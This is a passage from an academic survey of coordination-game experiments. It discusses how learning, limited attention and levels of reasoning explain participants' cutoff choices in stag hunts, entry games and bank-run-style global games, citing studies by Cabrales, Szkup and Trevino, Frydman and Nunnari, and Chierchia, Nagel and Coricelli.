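Here b/2 is 40, which is above every possible θ, and four rounds of deletion leave only the strategy of never acting. At first, many participants still acted after the most favorable signal. Only about 12 percent did so by the last rounds, and the decline took around 30 rounds of play. The participants' written comments show no sign of iterated reasoning. They seem to have stopped acting after earning nothing from it.

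Cabrales and colleagues then ran a version in which every gain and loss from acting was 40 percent as large. This doesn't change any best reply, so the theoretical prediction is the same. But people learn more slowly when mistakes cost less. Of eight groups with private signals, only four learned to stay out after the most favorable signal. Two learned to act, and in the other two about 60 to 66 percent still acted. This is strong evidence for learning, since no theory based only on best replies can explain the difference.

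Learning could also explain the low cutoffs in Szkup and Trevino's sessions with precise signals. If both partners use a cutoff of 19 and the noise is 1, their signals fall on opposite sides of it only about once in 130 rounds. The best reply to 19 is about 20.6, so players would need many small increases to reach the equilibrium at 35, and they almost never experience the failures that would prompt them to raise their cutoffs. With noise of 20 and a cutoff of 38, the partners' signals fall on opposite sides about once in six rounds, which gives them more reason to become cautious. The low cutoffs don't seem to require a fixed partner, because Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient cutoffs when they changed the pairs every round.

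Depositors rarely face the same bank run repeatedly, so the first rounds of these experiments may be a better guide to their behavior than the last. In the first rounds, more people depart from cutoffs or choose dominated actions.

### Limited attention and noisy perception

Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, propose that people perceive even plainly stated payoffs with some error because their attention is limited. If people use this attention efficiently, they will distinguish payoffs more sharply when the payoffs they face lie in a narrow range. The same game should then produce different behavior depending on which other games people expect to play. In the experiment, participants coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower distribution. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behavior to this noise.

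If each player perceives θ with her own errors, then θ is never truly public. This would explain why public and private information led to such similar behavior in the 15-person game. It fits Szkup and Trevino's public sessions less well, because tiny errors should push players towards the risk-dominant cutoff of 36, but most used 18.

Attention probably isn't the whole problem either, since participants in Szkup and Trevino's 2025 experiment acquired more information than was optimal in both the game and the individual task.

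### Reversing the sign

Chierchia, Nagel and Coricelli (2018), in *“Betting on nature” or “betting on others”*, gave 75 students in Trento the same choices between acting and a safe option, with both signs of b. The safe option paid S, which took 19 values between €1 and €15. In the stag hunt, acting paid €15 only if the other person also acted, so the gain from acting was 15A − S and b was 15. In the entry game, acting paid €15 only if the other person did not act, so the gain was 15(1 − A) − S and b was −15. Participants saw S exactly, changed partners each time and did not see the results until the end.

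| | Stag hunt (b = 15) | Entry game (b = −15) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who switched exactly once as S rose | 42% | 19% |
| Average number of switches | 2.7 | 4 |

So cutoffs were less than half as common under substitutes. Even in the stag hunt they were much rarer than in the experiments with feedback, although those experiments also used different tests of fit.

The irregular choices in the entry game don't contradict equilibrium theory. When S is public, each player in the symmetric equilibrium acts with probability 1 − S/15. A player who randomized this way independently for each decision would switch about seven times on average. The participants switched less often than that, but more often than a cutoff strategy allows.

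Chierchia and colleagues explain the switching by the number of steps people think ahead. In both games, somebody who expects others to choose at random acts when S is below 7.5. Somebody who thinks one step further expects others to behave this way. In the stag hunt she wants to match them, so she also switches once. In the entry game she wants to avoid them, so she switches three times. She acts when S is below 3, stays out between 3 and 7.5 because she expects too many others to act, acts between 7.5 and 12 because she expects most others to have stopped, and stays out again above 12.

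Using a mixture of such types taken from earlier research, they predict an average of 3.9 switches in the entry game, very close to the 4 they observed. The same mixture predicts about 2.7 in the stag hunt, which also matches the data. But it also predicts that about three quarters of the participants switch exactly once in the stag hunt, and only 42 percent did, so the matching averages make the explanation look better than it is. Some of the switching looks deliberate. Participants who switched more often had higher expected earnings in the entry game but lower ones in lotteries with the same prizes.

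Since S was public, these results can't show whether more precise private signals make a common cutoff harder to sustain under substitutes, as they should in the road game. They show that the sign of the interaction changes how people choose even when the possible payments are identical. Chierchia and colleagues cite two further studies in which playing with friends or with similar people made participants more willing to rely on the other player in stag hunts and less willing in entry games.
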